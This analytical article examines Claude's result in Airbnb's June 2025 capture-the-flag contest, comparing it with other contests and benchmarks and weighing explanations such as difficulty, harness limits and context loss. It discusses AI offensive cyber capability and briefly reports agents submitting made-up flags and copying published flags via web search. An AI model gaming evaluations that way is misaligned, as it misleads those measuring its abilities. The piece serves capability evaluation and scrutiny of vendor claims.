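# Claude in Airbnb's June 2025 capture-the-flag competition

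## The competition and the result Anthropic reported

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic entered Claude, its family of language models, in a hacking competition that Airbnb, the home-rental company, ran for invited teams from technology firms. It was a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, in which teams race to solve security puzzles and a leaderboard ranks them. Claude solved 13 of the 30 puzzles within an hour and stood in 4th place. It then solved two more in two days and finished 39th of about 180 teams. The only public record appears to be a list entry and a short paragraph in one post by Anthropic.

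### How a capture-the-flag contest works

The organisers of a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, named after the outdoor game, prepare a set of self-contained puzzles called challenges. Many are pieces of software with a deliberate weakness, and exploiting the weakness reveals a hidden string of text, the flag. A notice about the University of British Columbia's student team gave vulnerable programs and websites as the usual hiding places (UBC, 2022). Google (2024) listed reverse-engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), memory corruption, cryptography and web technologies among the subjects of its own contest.

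In a hypothetical easy challenge, the organisers publish an encrypted file with a hint that the key was chosen carelessly. A player guesses that the key is very short, writes code to try every possibility, and recovers readable text containing a flag. She submits the flag on the contest website, which checks it against the stored answer and adds points to her team's score. A contest that works like this gives no partial credit, so a team that has done nine tenths of the work on a challenge gets the same score for it as a team that never opened it.

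In many CTFs, every team gets the same puzzles, sorted by subject, and no team can interfere with another. Players call this format jeopardy-style, after the quiz show. The main alternative is attack-defence, where teams run vulnerable systems and try to break into each other's. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF finals 2025* (2025) is a player's account of a contest that included attack-defence. Airbnb's competition had a static set of challenges, so Claude did not face a live opponent.

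Airbnb, a home-rental company, has a CTF team, and such contests are a normal part of corporate security work. *The Passcode Cup*, a Christian Science Monitor report on a contest in Washington, already described them as commonplace training tools inside tech companies.

### How a language model takes part

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. To open a file, run a program or send a flag to a website, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, files and instructions and passes its answers on.

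With the encrypted file, the process would go roughly like this. The harness sends the model the challenge description and a list of commands it may use. The model replies with a command, such as one that prints the first few lines of the file. The harness runs the command on a real computer and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model submits a flag or hits some limit. A model that works in such a loop, without a person approving each step, is called an agent.

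The challenge description, the commands, their output and the failed attempts all have to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. An easy challenge may need a dozen rounds and never come near the limit, but a hard one may need hundreds. The harness then has to cut or condense the earlier text and may lose something important.

A harness can also start several copies of a model at once and give each a different challenge. Five people can split up the challenges too, but they can't work on thirty at the same time. An AI team's progress in the first hour of a CTF may partly reflect this difference.

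### Who entered Claude, and where the result appeared

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests Claude for dangerous abilities, entered Claude in the competition. Goldman (2025), in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*, wrote that the team had about 15 researchers. She also noted that it is part of Anthropic's policy division and is explicitly tasked with publicising its findings, which affects how far readers should rely on its reports.

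Anthropic published the result on 9 August 2025 in *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025), which covers seven contests, the most recent of which was Airbnb's. Anthropic keeps the same text at a second web address, and the Frontier Red Team's blog lists the post under another title, *Claude Does Cyber Competitions*, but these are all the same source.

On the day of the post, Keane Lucas, a member of the group, gave a 45-minute talk on the contests at DEF CON 33, the 2025 edition of a very large hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Claude--Climbing a CTF Scoreboard Near You* (Lucas, 2025) lists four of the other competitions in its abstract, but not Airbnb's.

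### The record

According to Anthropic, the competition ran from 24 to 26 June 2025. It was invite-only, for teams from "top tech companies", and about 180 teams entered, with at most five people each (so 900 people at the very most). What Claude did comes down to two readings of the scoreboard:

| | Within 60 minutes | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges solved | 13 of 30 (43%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
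| Place | 4th | 39th |
| Place as a share of about 180 teams | top 2% | top 22% |

Based on Anthropic's figures, Claude averaged about one solved challenge every four and a half minutes in the first hour. Over the next two days, it solved two of the remaining 17, or 12%.

Claude came 39th of 180 teams, ahead of more than three quarters of the field. Some retellings are less precise. ToxSec wrote in *Claude vs Humans* that Claude "settled mid-board after the grind", but the middle of the board would be around 90th place. The confusion perhaps arose because Claude solved half of the challenges.

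That last figure may overstate Claude's standing, because CTFs tend to attract teams that sign up and then do little or nothing. For PicoCTF, a contest for students, Anthropic reports that 6,533 of 10,460 teams solved at least one challenge. For Airbnb's competition it reports only "about 180 teams", and it's unclear whether that includes inactive teams. If the share of active teams was the same as in PicoCTF, about 112 teams were active, and 39th place would be in the top 35% of those. Invited company teams are probably more diligent than students worldwide, so the true correction is likely smaller and may be zero.

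### How a team drops from 4th to 39th without losing anything

A team that stops scoring can fall 35 places just because the other teams keep scoring. The following example is invented, since Anthropic has published nothing about the other teams' progress.

Suppose a team of five solves one challenge every two hours and works 16 hours a day for two days. This isn't a frantic pace, since members working on separate challenges would each need to solve only one every ten hours. Suppose also that Claude made one of its two later solves on each day.

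| | Claude | The invented team |
|---|---|---|
| After the first hour | 13 | 0 |
| End of the first day (16 working hours) | 14 | 8 |
| End of the second day (32 working hours) | 15 | 16 |

The team trails Claude by 13 challenges after an hour, is still well behind at the end of the first day, and passes Claude only with its last solve. If 35 teams do the same, and the three teams that led Claude after an hour stay ahead, Claude falls from 4th to 39th. The result is sensitive to the assumptions. With a ten-hour working day, the same team solves only 10 challenges and never catches up.

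The example also assumes that teams are ranked by the number of challenges they solve, which may not be true. Many contests give more points for harder challenges, and some change the point values during the game. According to the CTFtime entry for the 2026 BSidesSF contest, a challenge there loses value as more teams solve it, so a team's score can fall even when the team does nothing. CTFtime is a site that lists such events.

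Under a rule like that, the challenges Claude solved in its first hour could have lost value. If an easy challenge ended up worth 100 points and a hard one 400 (again, invented numbers), fifteen easy solves would come to 1,500 points. A team with nine easy solves and three hard ones would have 2,100, and would rank higher despite solving three fewer challenges. Some contests reward speed instead, which would have worked in Claude's favour. So we can't tell from 39th place whether 38 teams solved more than 15 challenges, or how hard Claude's 15 were.

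### What Anthropic left out

The scoring rules are one of many things that Anthropic does not give for this event. The others that matter most:

- The version of Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had been out since May 2025, so one of those seems likely, but Anthropic names neither. The difference could matter a good deal for a contest in which Claude got stuck. In Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), the company reported that Opus 4 had become markedly better at changing its approach instead of persisting with one that had failed.
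- The harness, meaning which tools Claude had and how the software dealt with a full context window.
- The number of copies running in parallel. Anthropic used several at once in an earlier contest and credits them with part of Claude's speed there. It doesn't say whether it did so at Airbnb.
- Human help. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), a preview of Lucas's talk, has some detail on earlier contests: Lucas used the Claude.ai chat site and the programming tool Claude Code, at a time when Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's most advanced available model, and the team mostly stepped in only when Claude needed some software installed. It would be a mistake to carry this over to Airbnb, which Axios does not mention and which took place after newer models had come out.
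- Whether Claude kept working. "Only two more over the next two days" is compatible with agents that hammered at the remaining challenges day and night. It is also compatible with agents that Anthropic switched off on the first evening.
- The subjects and difficulty of the 30 challenges, and whether all of them were open from the start. Some organisers release challenges in batches. If Airbnb did, then 13 solves in the first hour would be 13 out of some smaller number.
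- Which 15 challenges Claude solved, when the last two solves came, and how many wrong flags it submitted along the way. The last of these isn't an idle question, because Lucas listed made-up flags among Claude's failures at another contest.

### Whether anyone else has confirmed it

Other contests that year have public records. The Google CTF opened the day after Airbnb's competition closed, and its CTFtime page lists the format, subjects, number of teams (276) and ranking. In March, Hack The Box, a security training company, held a contest between AI agents and humans with the research group Palisade Research. Hack The Box published its own account of the results the following month in *AI vs Human* (2025), so readers can compare Anthropic's claims about Claude in that contest with the organizer's account.

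No scoreboard, company report or write-up by a rival team has come to light for the Airbnb competition. This is not especially suspicious, since the host of a private event for invited companies has no particular reason to publish anything. Goldman (2025), in *Hacker, bodyguard, target*, reported after the talk that Claude had entered seven competitions and often landed in the top quarter, but did not single out Airbnb's. Axios also reported that Claude reached fourth place within twenty minutes in one contest, which could easily be mistaken for the Airbnb result. But that contest had 20 challenges, and Lucas started late because he was moving a couch, which matches Anthropic's account of the Hack The Box event.

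An online index of conference talks links to a video of Lucas's talk, but no transcript appears to be available. Even if he describes the Airbnb contest in detail, the talk would still be Anthropic's account of its own entry.

So we have only Anthropic's word for the result, but there are decent reasons to believe the basic numbers. In the same list, Anthropic reports two contests in which Claude solved nothing. If it had wanted to flatter its model, it could have left those out, or reported the 4th place without the 39th. The post also thanks "the Airbnb CTF team", who presumably have the scoreboard and could object to a false figure. That doesn't confirm the result, though, and it doesn't supply the missing details. The missing details limit what anyone can infer from the result more than any doubt about whether Claude came 39th.

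## How Anthropic and others read the result

Anthropic and the pseudonymous blogger ToxSec each published a post in which they name the Airbnb contest and draw conclusions from it. Other journalists and researchers wrote about all seven of Claude's contests or about AI hacking in general, so their views apply to the Airbnb result only by extension.

### Fast at simple tasks

Anthropic draws a modest conclusion from the Airbnb contest itself. It writes that the contest "showed once again that Claude can do simpler cyber tasks quickly", so experts could leave those tasks to a model and spend more time on hard problems.

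Solving 13 challenges in an hour is good evidence that Claude was fast. It's less clear how Anthropic knows the challenges were simple. Its researchers may have looked at them, but haven't published anything about them. If they inferred that the challenges were simple from how quickly Claude finished, the claim that Claude does simple tasks quickly is close to circular.

The more worrying conclusion, about attackers, rests on the whole series of contests. The argument goes roughly like this:

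1. AI can automate and speed up the simpler kinds of exploit.
2. Attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders need to succeed every time. (Anthropic calls this a truism.)
3. So defenders will have a harder time, at least in the near term.

This is a claim about the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines the balance by how much each side must invest to win. Andrew Lohn notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that the term can also refer to other things, such as the extent of the damage. Anthropic seems to have cost and skill in mind, because its post mentions the falling price of language models and a user with limited coding ability whom Anthropic had banned for developing malware with Claude.

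An example with invented numbers shows how the second step works. Suppose a company's systems have 200 places where a simple flaw could be, and each has a 1% chance of containing one that the staff have missed. An attacker with time to check ten places finds a way in about 10% of the time. An attacker with cheap agents checks all 200 and finds a way in about 87% of the time, even though the company's security is no worse than before.

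The obvious reply is that the company can run the same agents first. If it does, and cuts the chance of a missed flaw to 0.1% per place, the attacker who checks everything gets in only 18% of the time. That is a huge improvement on 87%, but still worse than the original 10%. When attackers check 20 times as many places, defenders have to leave about a twentieth as many flaws just to break even. (This treats the flaws as independent, which is generous, since a company that is careless in one place is probably careless in others.)

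Anthropic largely accepts the reply. In its post about the contest, it called Claude's speed promising for automated penetration testing, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. In an October 2025 post about Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described AI systems for defenders as the most scalable answer to malicious use. It also wrote that Claude's skill at CTF challenges had been a by-product of general training, and that the company didn't want to rely on general progress alone to equip defenders.

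The reply has two problems, though. First, finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many organisations struggle with even basic security practices, so better defensive tools may not reach them in time. Second, according to Anthropic's own post, active network defence needs persistence, and limits on context and memory are obstacles to automating it fully. A model that works well only for short periods is more useful to someone probing thousands of companies than to someone guarding one network all year.

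The "succeed only once" premise is also weaker than it sounds. It describes the first break-in fairly well, but an intruder usually has to take several more steps before doing serious harm, and a defender who notices any one of them may be able to stop the attack. In November 2025, several months after the Airbnb contest, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov wrote in *GPT-5 at CTFs* that AI systems still needed human guidance to chain single exploits into a complete campaign.

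So the argument seems reasonable for simple break-ins at badly defended organisations, but much weaker for attacks as a whole. Anthropic doesn't claim to know the long-term outcome. It suggests that models could make software safer, for example by helping to translate old C and C++ code into Rust, which prevents many memory errors, but could also make it less safe if AI-written code contains the same mistakes everywhere.

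### Are AI agents underrated?

On 5 August 2025, four days before Anthropic's post, Axios reported that the Frontier Red Team was concerned that the security community hadn't fully grasped how far AI agents had come, or how much defenders could do with them. "The pace is kind of ridiculous," said Keane Lucas, the team member who entered Claude in the contests. Logan Graham, who leads the team, thought it "really probable" that models would get much better at security tasks very soon, and wanted defenders to start using them.

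The argument for this view is that Claude did well with little human effort. Lucas first entered it in a contest on a whim, from a hotel, by pasting a challenge into the public chat site. A serious attempt should work better, so people who have only tried a chatbot on a puzzle or two will tend to underestimate what is possible.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, tried opening this work to outsiders by running AI tracks at two CTFs and offering a total of $7,500 in bounties. The AI teams ranked in the top 5% at one event and the top 10% at the other, and Petrov and Volkov concluded that some earlier evaluations had "dramatically underestimated" AI. If they are right, Claude may have been able to solve more than the 15 challenges it solved at Airbnb that week.

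*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) includes a later anecdote that supports the same reading. The researchers asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy, and the organisers said that language models weren't much help and that no policy was necessary. The researchers then built an agent that solved twenty of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

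But the organisers are only one group within the security community, and neither Lucas nor Graham cited a survey of what security professionals believed. There is a little evidence on the other side. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of the participants in another CTF, the HackYeah CTF Village, used AI, so many players had evidently noticed that it was useful. Graham also told Goldman that people who join his team are probably more "AGI-pilled" than most, by which he means convinced that models will keep getting better. He could still be right, but he isn't a neutral judge of whether others are behind.

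Axios described Claude climbing to fourth place in twenty minutes, apparently at Hack The Box and not at Airbnb. That climb was even faster, with Claude solving 11 challenges in the first ten minutes and five more in the next ten. Anthropic separately reports that Claude finished the Hack The Box competition in fourth place among the eight AI teams, which is a different result from the one Axios described.

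### A ceiling

ToxSec read the same results as showing a limit: "The ceiling still belongs to the best humans. But the floor just rose". It argues that models quickly solve challenges that resemble known exploits but stall when they have to invent something. It cites the Airbnb contest, contrasting the 13 quick solves with the two days in which Claude "barely moved the scoreboard".

ToxSec advised bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws to companies, to let AI do the first pass over a target and save their own effort for flaws that depend on how a business works or that involve several systems at once.

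Sharon Goldman of Fortune wrote in her August 2025 newsletter that Claude sometimes matched elite human teams but "lagged badly on the hardest problems". Anthropic also conceded that Claude fell behind the best human teams on the toughest challenges. Both were describing all seven contests rather than Airbnb's alone. Goldman's September article on the Frontier Red Team quotes Yann LeCun, then chief scientist at Meta's AI research lab, who called current models "dumber than a cat". He was arguing that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, so it would be a stretch to count this as a view about hacking contests.

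The pattern at Airbnb certainly looks like Claude reached a limit, but it doesn't show that this limit was lower than everyone else's. We'd need to know that human teams solved the challenges Claude missed, and Anthropic hasn't published solve counts for this contest. Anthropic does say that Claude usually struggled on the same tasks as other competitors in its CTF contests generally. If hardly any team solved the last ten challenges, for example, then Claude's limit was not far below the human one.

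A ceiling wouldn't be very reassuring anyway, because attackers don't need the hardest exploits if simple ones work. So one can agree with ToxSec about the best humans and with Anthropic about the danger to badly defended companies. ToxSec more or less holds both views, since it writes that the higher floor matters more for everyday web security than the final puzzles do.

### One entry, reported by the entrant

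A more cautious reading is that a single self-reported result without logs supports very little. No one appears to have published this objection about the Airbnb entry, so most of what follows is this report's own analysis.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) criticizes Anthropic and other vendors for leaving essential details out of their reports on cyber results, such as how the agent worked, how much text it processed and what it cost. It argues that outsiders can't verify the claims without such details. It also notes that some challenges in one Anthropic evaluation took up to 30 attempts. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops a rival hacking agent. Their criticism was aimed at the reports that accompany new models, but it applies at least as well to the Airbnb entry, because Anthropic published even less about it.

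Their own results show why the details matter. At a contest with 8,129 teams, their agent ranked 22nd after three hours. They then switched it off, and it finished 859th. Without that explanation, the drop would look far worse than Claude's. Anthropic gives no reason for Claude's drop in the Airbnb contest.

Teams can publish full records of a model's contest entries. Reworr and colleagues put the transcripts of GPT-5's entries online, so anyone can check how much help the model had.

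The sample is also small. If Airbnb's 30 challenges were a random draw from a larger pool, 15 solves would be consistent with a success rate on that pool of between about a third and two thirds. They weren't a random draw, though, since the organisers presumably chose a mix of easy and hard challenges.

Experts told Goldman that the red team's publicity is good for Anthropic's business, especially in Washington. Jen Weedon, who lectures at Columbia University and studies the testing of AI systems, said that "security and safety talk doubles as strategy". The benefit to its business gives Anthropic a reason to emphasise what its model can do. Its one paragraph interpreting the Airbnb result is entirely about the first hour, and the other two days appear only in the list of results. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some sceptics have since accused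 Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking ability of a later Claude model.

If the number is right, one instance is enough to establish that Claude could solve 13 challenges in an hour, but not why it stopped or how it would do in the next contest.

### Where the readings part

The main disagreements are:

- Why Claude stopped scoring. The ceiling reading depends on the remaining challenges having been too hard for it. If Claude ran out of context, or had poor tools, or Anthropic simply stopped running it, then the result fits better with the view that people underrate these systems.
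- How strong 39th place was against humans. This depends partly on who counts as a competitor. Reworr and colleagues report that GPT-5 came 25th in one contest, which beats 93% of the teams that solved anything and 97% of those that registered. It also depends on whether a leaderboard measures skill at all. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that contests of this type have become speed tests, which favour whoever can run many agents at once. By 2026, OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* was making a related complaint, that rankings increasingly reflect how much a team spends on running models.
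- Whether the limit would last. Graham expected rapid improvement. ToxSec wrote only that AI wouldn't replace elite hackers "tomorrow", which is compatible with its doing so a year or two later. So the two may disagree less about the future than about which half of the result to stress.
- Whether contest skill carries over to real attacks. Anthropic's argument about attackers needs it to, at least for simple exploits. A CTF player knows that a flaw exists and finds out at once whether an answer is right, and an attacker facing a real company often knows neither.

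## Why Claude stopped scoring after the first hour

Claude may have stopped scoring after the first hour of Airbnb's competition because the remaining challenges were too hard for it. The harness may have held it back, perhaps because Anthropic put little work into elicitation. Or Claude may have lost track of what it was doing as the work went on.

No log of the Airbnb attempt is public, so the closest thing to a test is Claude's record in the six other contests that Anthropic describes:

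| Contest (2025) | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, qualifier (8 February) | Defending a network, 8 hours | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF (7–17 March) | Puzzles for students | 32 of 41 solved, 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box AI vs Human (14–16 March) | Puzzles | 19 of 20 solved, 30th of 161 |
| Western Regional, regional round (28 March) | Defending a network, 16 hours over two days | 6th of 9 |
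| PlaidCTF (4 April) | Hard puzzles | None solved |
| DEF CON qualifier (12–14 April) | Very hard puzzles | None solved |

All six earlier contests took place before the Claude 4 models came out in May. If Anthropic used one of those models at Airbnb, Claude may no longer have had some of the weaknesses that the earlier contests exposed.

### Too hard for the model

Claude solved 95% of the challenges at Hack The Box, 78% at PicoCTF and none at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier. Its success rate fell roughly as the difficulty rose. CTFtime lists the Hack The Box challenges as "Very Easy to Medium", while about 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF solved nothing. Claude made numerous attempts at PlaidCTF, so lack of effort doesn't explain its failure there. The DEF CON result is weaker evidence, since Anthropic expected Claude to do badly and doesn't report how hard Claude tried. Claude's 50% at Airbnb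 would fit a contest with both easy and hard challenges.

At Hack The Box, Claude got stuck on only one challenge. Every other AI team missed it too, and only about 14% of the human teams solved it, the lowest rate of any challenge in the contest. Anthropic gives this as an example of Claude struggling on the same tasks as other competitors. That's true of the field as a whole, but less true of the teams near Claude on the scoreboard. Petrov and Volkov's ranking implies that 33 teams solved at least 19 of the 20 challenges. Four or five of these were AI teams (sources differ), and according to Hack The Box, 19 human teams solved everything. So about two thirds of the human teams that did at least as well as Claude solved the challenge that every AI team missed.

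It's unclear why the AI teams failed. Hack The Box guessed that the challenge involved scrambled code or required players to inspect a program's memory while it ran, which it thought AI agents couldn't do. But Palisade had entered Claude Code, which can run programs, so the second guess doesn't explain every team's failure.

A limit on how hard a challenge Claude can solve would also help explain why its score rose early and then went flat. If one copy of Claude works on each challenge, the copies solve everything within the model's reach at about the same time, often in minutes, and the score then stops rising. Five people with the same abilities would take much longer to reach that point.

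Human teams slow down as well, because they tend to do the easy challenges first. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published scores over time for the Dragos OT CTF, a 48-hour contest about industrial systems. The five best human teams averaged 1,351 points an hour in the first seven hours and 245 an hour after that, a drop by a factor of 5.5. The same calculation for Claude at Airbnb gives a factor of nearly 40, if the contest lasted 48 hours and both late solves came after the seventh hour. If either came sooner, the factor is higher. The comparison is rough because the human figures count points while Claude's count solves, and because the best teams are by definition ones that kept scoring. Still, Claude seems to have slowed far more than strong human teams do.

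More effort might not have helped much. *Reveree* (2026) tested newer models on reverse-engineering challenges and found that raising the budget from $3 to $5 per challenge turned 14% of a Claude Opus model's failures into solves. Prompting OpenAI's Codex not to give up did the same for 10–15% of the runs it had abandoned. The failed agents tended to work out a program's general structure but not the details they needed. At Airbnb, Claude went on to solve two of its 17 remaining challenges, or about 12%. The close match is probably luck, but a few late solves are what one would expect if extra effort rarely helps.

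*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Agents could submit three flags per challenge, and 83 of their 90 successes came on the first submission. But an agent can try many approaches before it submits anything, so this is weak evidence about persistence.

### Held back by the harness

At Hack The Box, Anthropic's researcher started Claude 32 minutes late and then left it to work alone. Claude had tools for reading the challenge files and submitting flags, and several copies tackled different challenges at once. Teams with equal scores ranked by speed, so the delay was costly. Anthropic calculates that with a punctual start Claude would have kept pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes and finished 22nd, ahead of all the other AI teams. (That doesn't quite fit Petrov and Volkov's ranking, in which the best AI team came 20th. Their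 list does support the actual result, since it has an unnamed frontier lab's entry in 30th place with 19 solves, almost certainly Claude.)

So Claude's harness was good enough for that contest, but the organisers had made the challenges easy for harnesses to handle. Players could solve every challenge on their own computers without connecting to another machine, and the organisers set the difficulty so that one of Palisade's agents would solve about half of them.

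Palisade's second tournament, an AI track at Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, started a week later. It was much less convenient because about two thirds of the challenges required players to interact with an external machine. Palisade's Claude Code entry had solved 19 of 20 challenges in the first tournament but solved only 5 of 62 in this one. Petrov and Volkov blame their harness, which they hadn't designed for external machines.

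This is the best evidence that a harness could have caused the stall at Airbnb. If Claude's tools worked for only some kinds of challenge, it could have solved the easier ones among them in an hour and had almost nothing left that it could attempt properly. But the harness doesn't explain everything even at Cyber Apocalypse. About 20 of the challenges didn't need an external machine, and Palisade's entry still missed at least three quarters of those. The best agent, from Alias Robotics, solved 20 of the 62 challenges and ran for only three hours, so 20 isn't a firm limit on what an agent could solve.

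Claude's results at PicoCTF also show how much tools matter. Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher was copying challenges into the chat site by hand, and did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security tools. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, a study of another live contest, similarly found that poor prompting by the human players was often the bottleneck, and that agents working by themselves came second overall. Anthropic presumably didn't go back to copying challenges by hand at Airbnb, because it would have been hard to solve 13 in an hour that way.

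A better harness might still have helped. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) raised an agent's success rate on old PicoCTF problems by more than 40% relative to its starting point, using eight hours on a single high-end AI chip. Their methods included repeated attempts and letting the model rewrite its own prompts. A gain of that size would have taken Claude from 15 solves to 21. But they used a small open model, which probably had more room for improvement than Claude, and the gains shrank as they added attempts. An agent also sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, and giving it more rounds did little to fix this.

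Someone may also need to notice when an agent stops. 0ca entered a contest for AI agents and had to encourage Claude Code and Codex to try new approaches when they gave up (*Neurogrid CTF*, 2025). Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone did this for Claude in Airbnb's competition.

### Losing track over long work

In the collegiate defence contests, Claude had to look after a whole network for hours, which produced far more text than a context window can hold. Anthropic prompted Claude to save a summary of its progress to a file when the window was nearly full, so that it could carry on. This generally worked, but it failed in some strange ways.

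One server played an animation of an aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's context window. The harness summarised the text and passed the summary to a new copy of Claude, which had no record of trying to log on, and Claude never got in. A human can stop the animation by pressing Control+C, as Keane Lucas pointed out to Axios. In the qualifier, Claude eventually stopped working and wrote mock philosophy about the network's security. Anthropic says it still doesn't entirely understand why.

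The same problem probably doesn't explain the Airbnb result. That contest lasted for days, but a CTF like it doesn't require days of continuous thought. The challenges are separate, so a harness can give each one to a new copy of Claude with an empty context window. PicoCTF lasted ten days, and Claude still solved most of its challenges.

Claude could have lost track within a single hard challenge, though. A program that prints thousands of lines of machine code can fill a context window in minutes. *CTFExplorer* (2026), a study of agents attacking websites, found that successful runs were fairly short and usually involved one or two agents, while dead ends often went on for several hundred rounds and involved more agents. The extra agents mostly came in when the earlier ones were already uncertain, so the trouble probably started before the handovers rather than being caused by them.

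### How strong is 39th place?

Claude's place in the top 22% at Airbnb depends on whether inactive teams count. Three results from other contests show how much that can matter:

| | Rank | Teams registered | Teams that solved something | Rank among registered | Rank among scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, PicoCTF | 297 | 10,460 | 6,533 | top 3% | top 5% |
| Claude, Hack The Box | 30 | 403 | 158 | top 7% | top 19% |
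| Alias Robotics' agent, Cyber Apocalypse | 859 | 8,129 | 3,994 | top 11% | top 22% |

Anthropic isn't consistent about whether it counts registered or active teams. Its "top 3%" for PicoCTF is out of every registered team, but the 161 teams it gives for Hack The Box must be roughly the active ones, since 403 had registered. If the 180 at Airbnb counts registered teams, and the same share were active as at Hack The Box, then about 71 teams solved anything and Claude finished slightly below the middle of them. That's probably too pessimistic for an invite-only contest.

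Leaving out inactive teams seems right in principle, because a team that never turns up gives no evidence of skill. But leaving out every team with no solves also removes those that tried and failed, including Claude at PlaidCTF. It would be best to count the teams that opened at least one challenge. Organisers can often find this number in their logs, and Airbnb may be able to.

It is also unclear how to count Claude's entry if Anthropic ran many copies of Claude against teams of at most five people. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran several agents in live contests through one shared account, because separate accounts would inflate the number of teams and distort the ranking. But when agents share an account, a single scoreboard entry can represent any amount of work.

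Extra copies of Claude clearly help with easy challenges. Whether they help with a hard one depends on why the copies fail. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts give a 64% chance that at least one works, but if every copy lacks the same piece of knowledge, 20 attempts are no better than one. People on a team usually have different specialities, so they are less likely to all get stuck for the same reason. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a winning team that tried to get the same benefit from AI by running several different models. Another model coordinated them and passed useful discoveries to any agent that got stuck.

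Running parallel copies probably helped Claude more in reaching 4th place after an hour than in finishing 39th. The number of people on a team isn't decisive either, since a team of two came second at Hack The Box. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question. The number of copies matters when judging whether Claude is as skilled as a professional, but someone worried about attackers should mostly care how much the copies cost.

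### What would settle it

Difficulty seems the most likely main cause. It fits Claude's results across the contests and explains the sudden stop without assuming that anything broke. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* describes a similar pattern that Hack The Box saw in a later contest. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times faster than the human teams but solved at most 32 of the 36 challenges, while one human team solved them all.

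A poor harness is a serious alternative explanation and could easily account for some of the 15 challenges Claude missed. Losing track during long tasks seems less likely to have mattered much in this kind of contest. These explanations all assume that Anthropic kept Claude running after the first hour.

Three kinds of data from Airbnb or Anthropic would help:

- The number of teams that solved each challenge. If most teams solved the ones that Claude missed, and those nearly all needed a web browser, for example, the harness would be the obvious suspect.
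- Logs of Claude's attempts. These would show when the copies stopped, whether their tools failed, and whether any of them found the right idea and then lost it in a summary.
- A rerun of the same model on the same 30 challenges with a different harness. If Claude solved 22 this time, difficulty couldn't be the main reason it stopped at 15. The rerun would have to block access to published solutions. When Lee and colleagues gave an agent web search on a set of old CTF challenges, its success rate rose from 13% to 24%, but it had copied many of the flags from the internet.

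## Whether the limit lasted and whether contest skill carries over to real attacks

Other contests and tests suggest that the limit Claude reached in June 2025, whatever caused it, didn't last long, although no one seems to have published a rerun of Airbnb's challenges with a newer model. It's harder to establish whether the same skill works against real organisations, because a contest leaves out most of what an attacker has to do.

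### Tests on fixed sets of challenges

Cybench is a public set of 40 professional-level challenges from four past contests. Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, notes that the hardest took a human team almost 25 hours. Anthropic has run Claude on most of the set for several generations of models:

| Model | Released | Attempts per challenge | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 10 | 35.9% |
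| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 10 | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 | 100% |

The first two rows come from Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) and cover 37 of the 40 challenges. The other two come from *Cybench*, a web page that copies Anthropic's later figures, and cover 35 of them. The Airbnb contest falls between the first two rows.

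Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about a third of the challenges within five attempts, and that doubling the number of attempts barely raised its score. Using a newer model helped far more than adding attempts. Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, did with ten.

The closest test of the models Anthropic most likely used at Airbnb is by Irregular, a security company then called Pattern Labs. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* gives success rates of 65% for Claude Opus 4 and 52% for Claude Sonnet 4 on 48 challenges. Claude's 50% at Airbnb is similar, but this means little because the two sets of challenges may differ a lot in difficulty. Anthropic wrote that in the same tests, the models still had trouble keeping to long plans when they met unexpected obstacles.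 That could describe a stall on a hard challenge, though the tests also included simulated networks, where long plans matter more.

A perfect score on Cybench doesn't mean Opus 4.6 would have solved all 30 of Airbnb's challenges. Solutions to old challenges are often public, so a model may have seen them in training. Shapira cites *CTFusion*, a study of live contests by Lee, Bae and Yun, in which success fell from 14.4% on old challenges to 6.3% on fresh ones. Scores also vary between challenge sets. Opus 4.5 solved 89% of Cybench but only 59% of another public collection of 200 challenges, though it was tested in a different harness.

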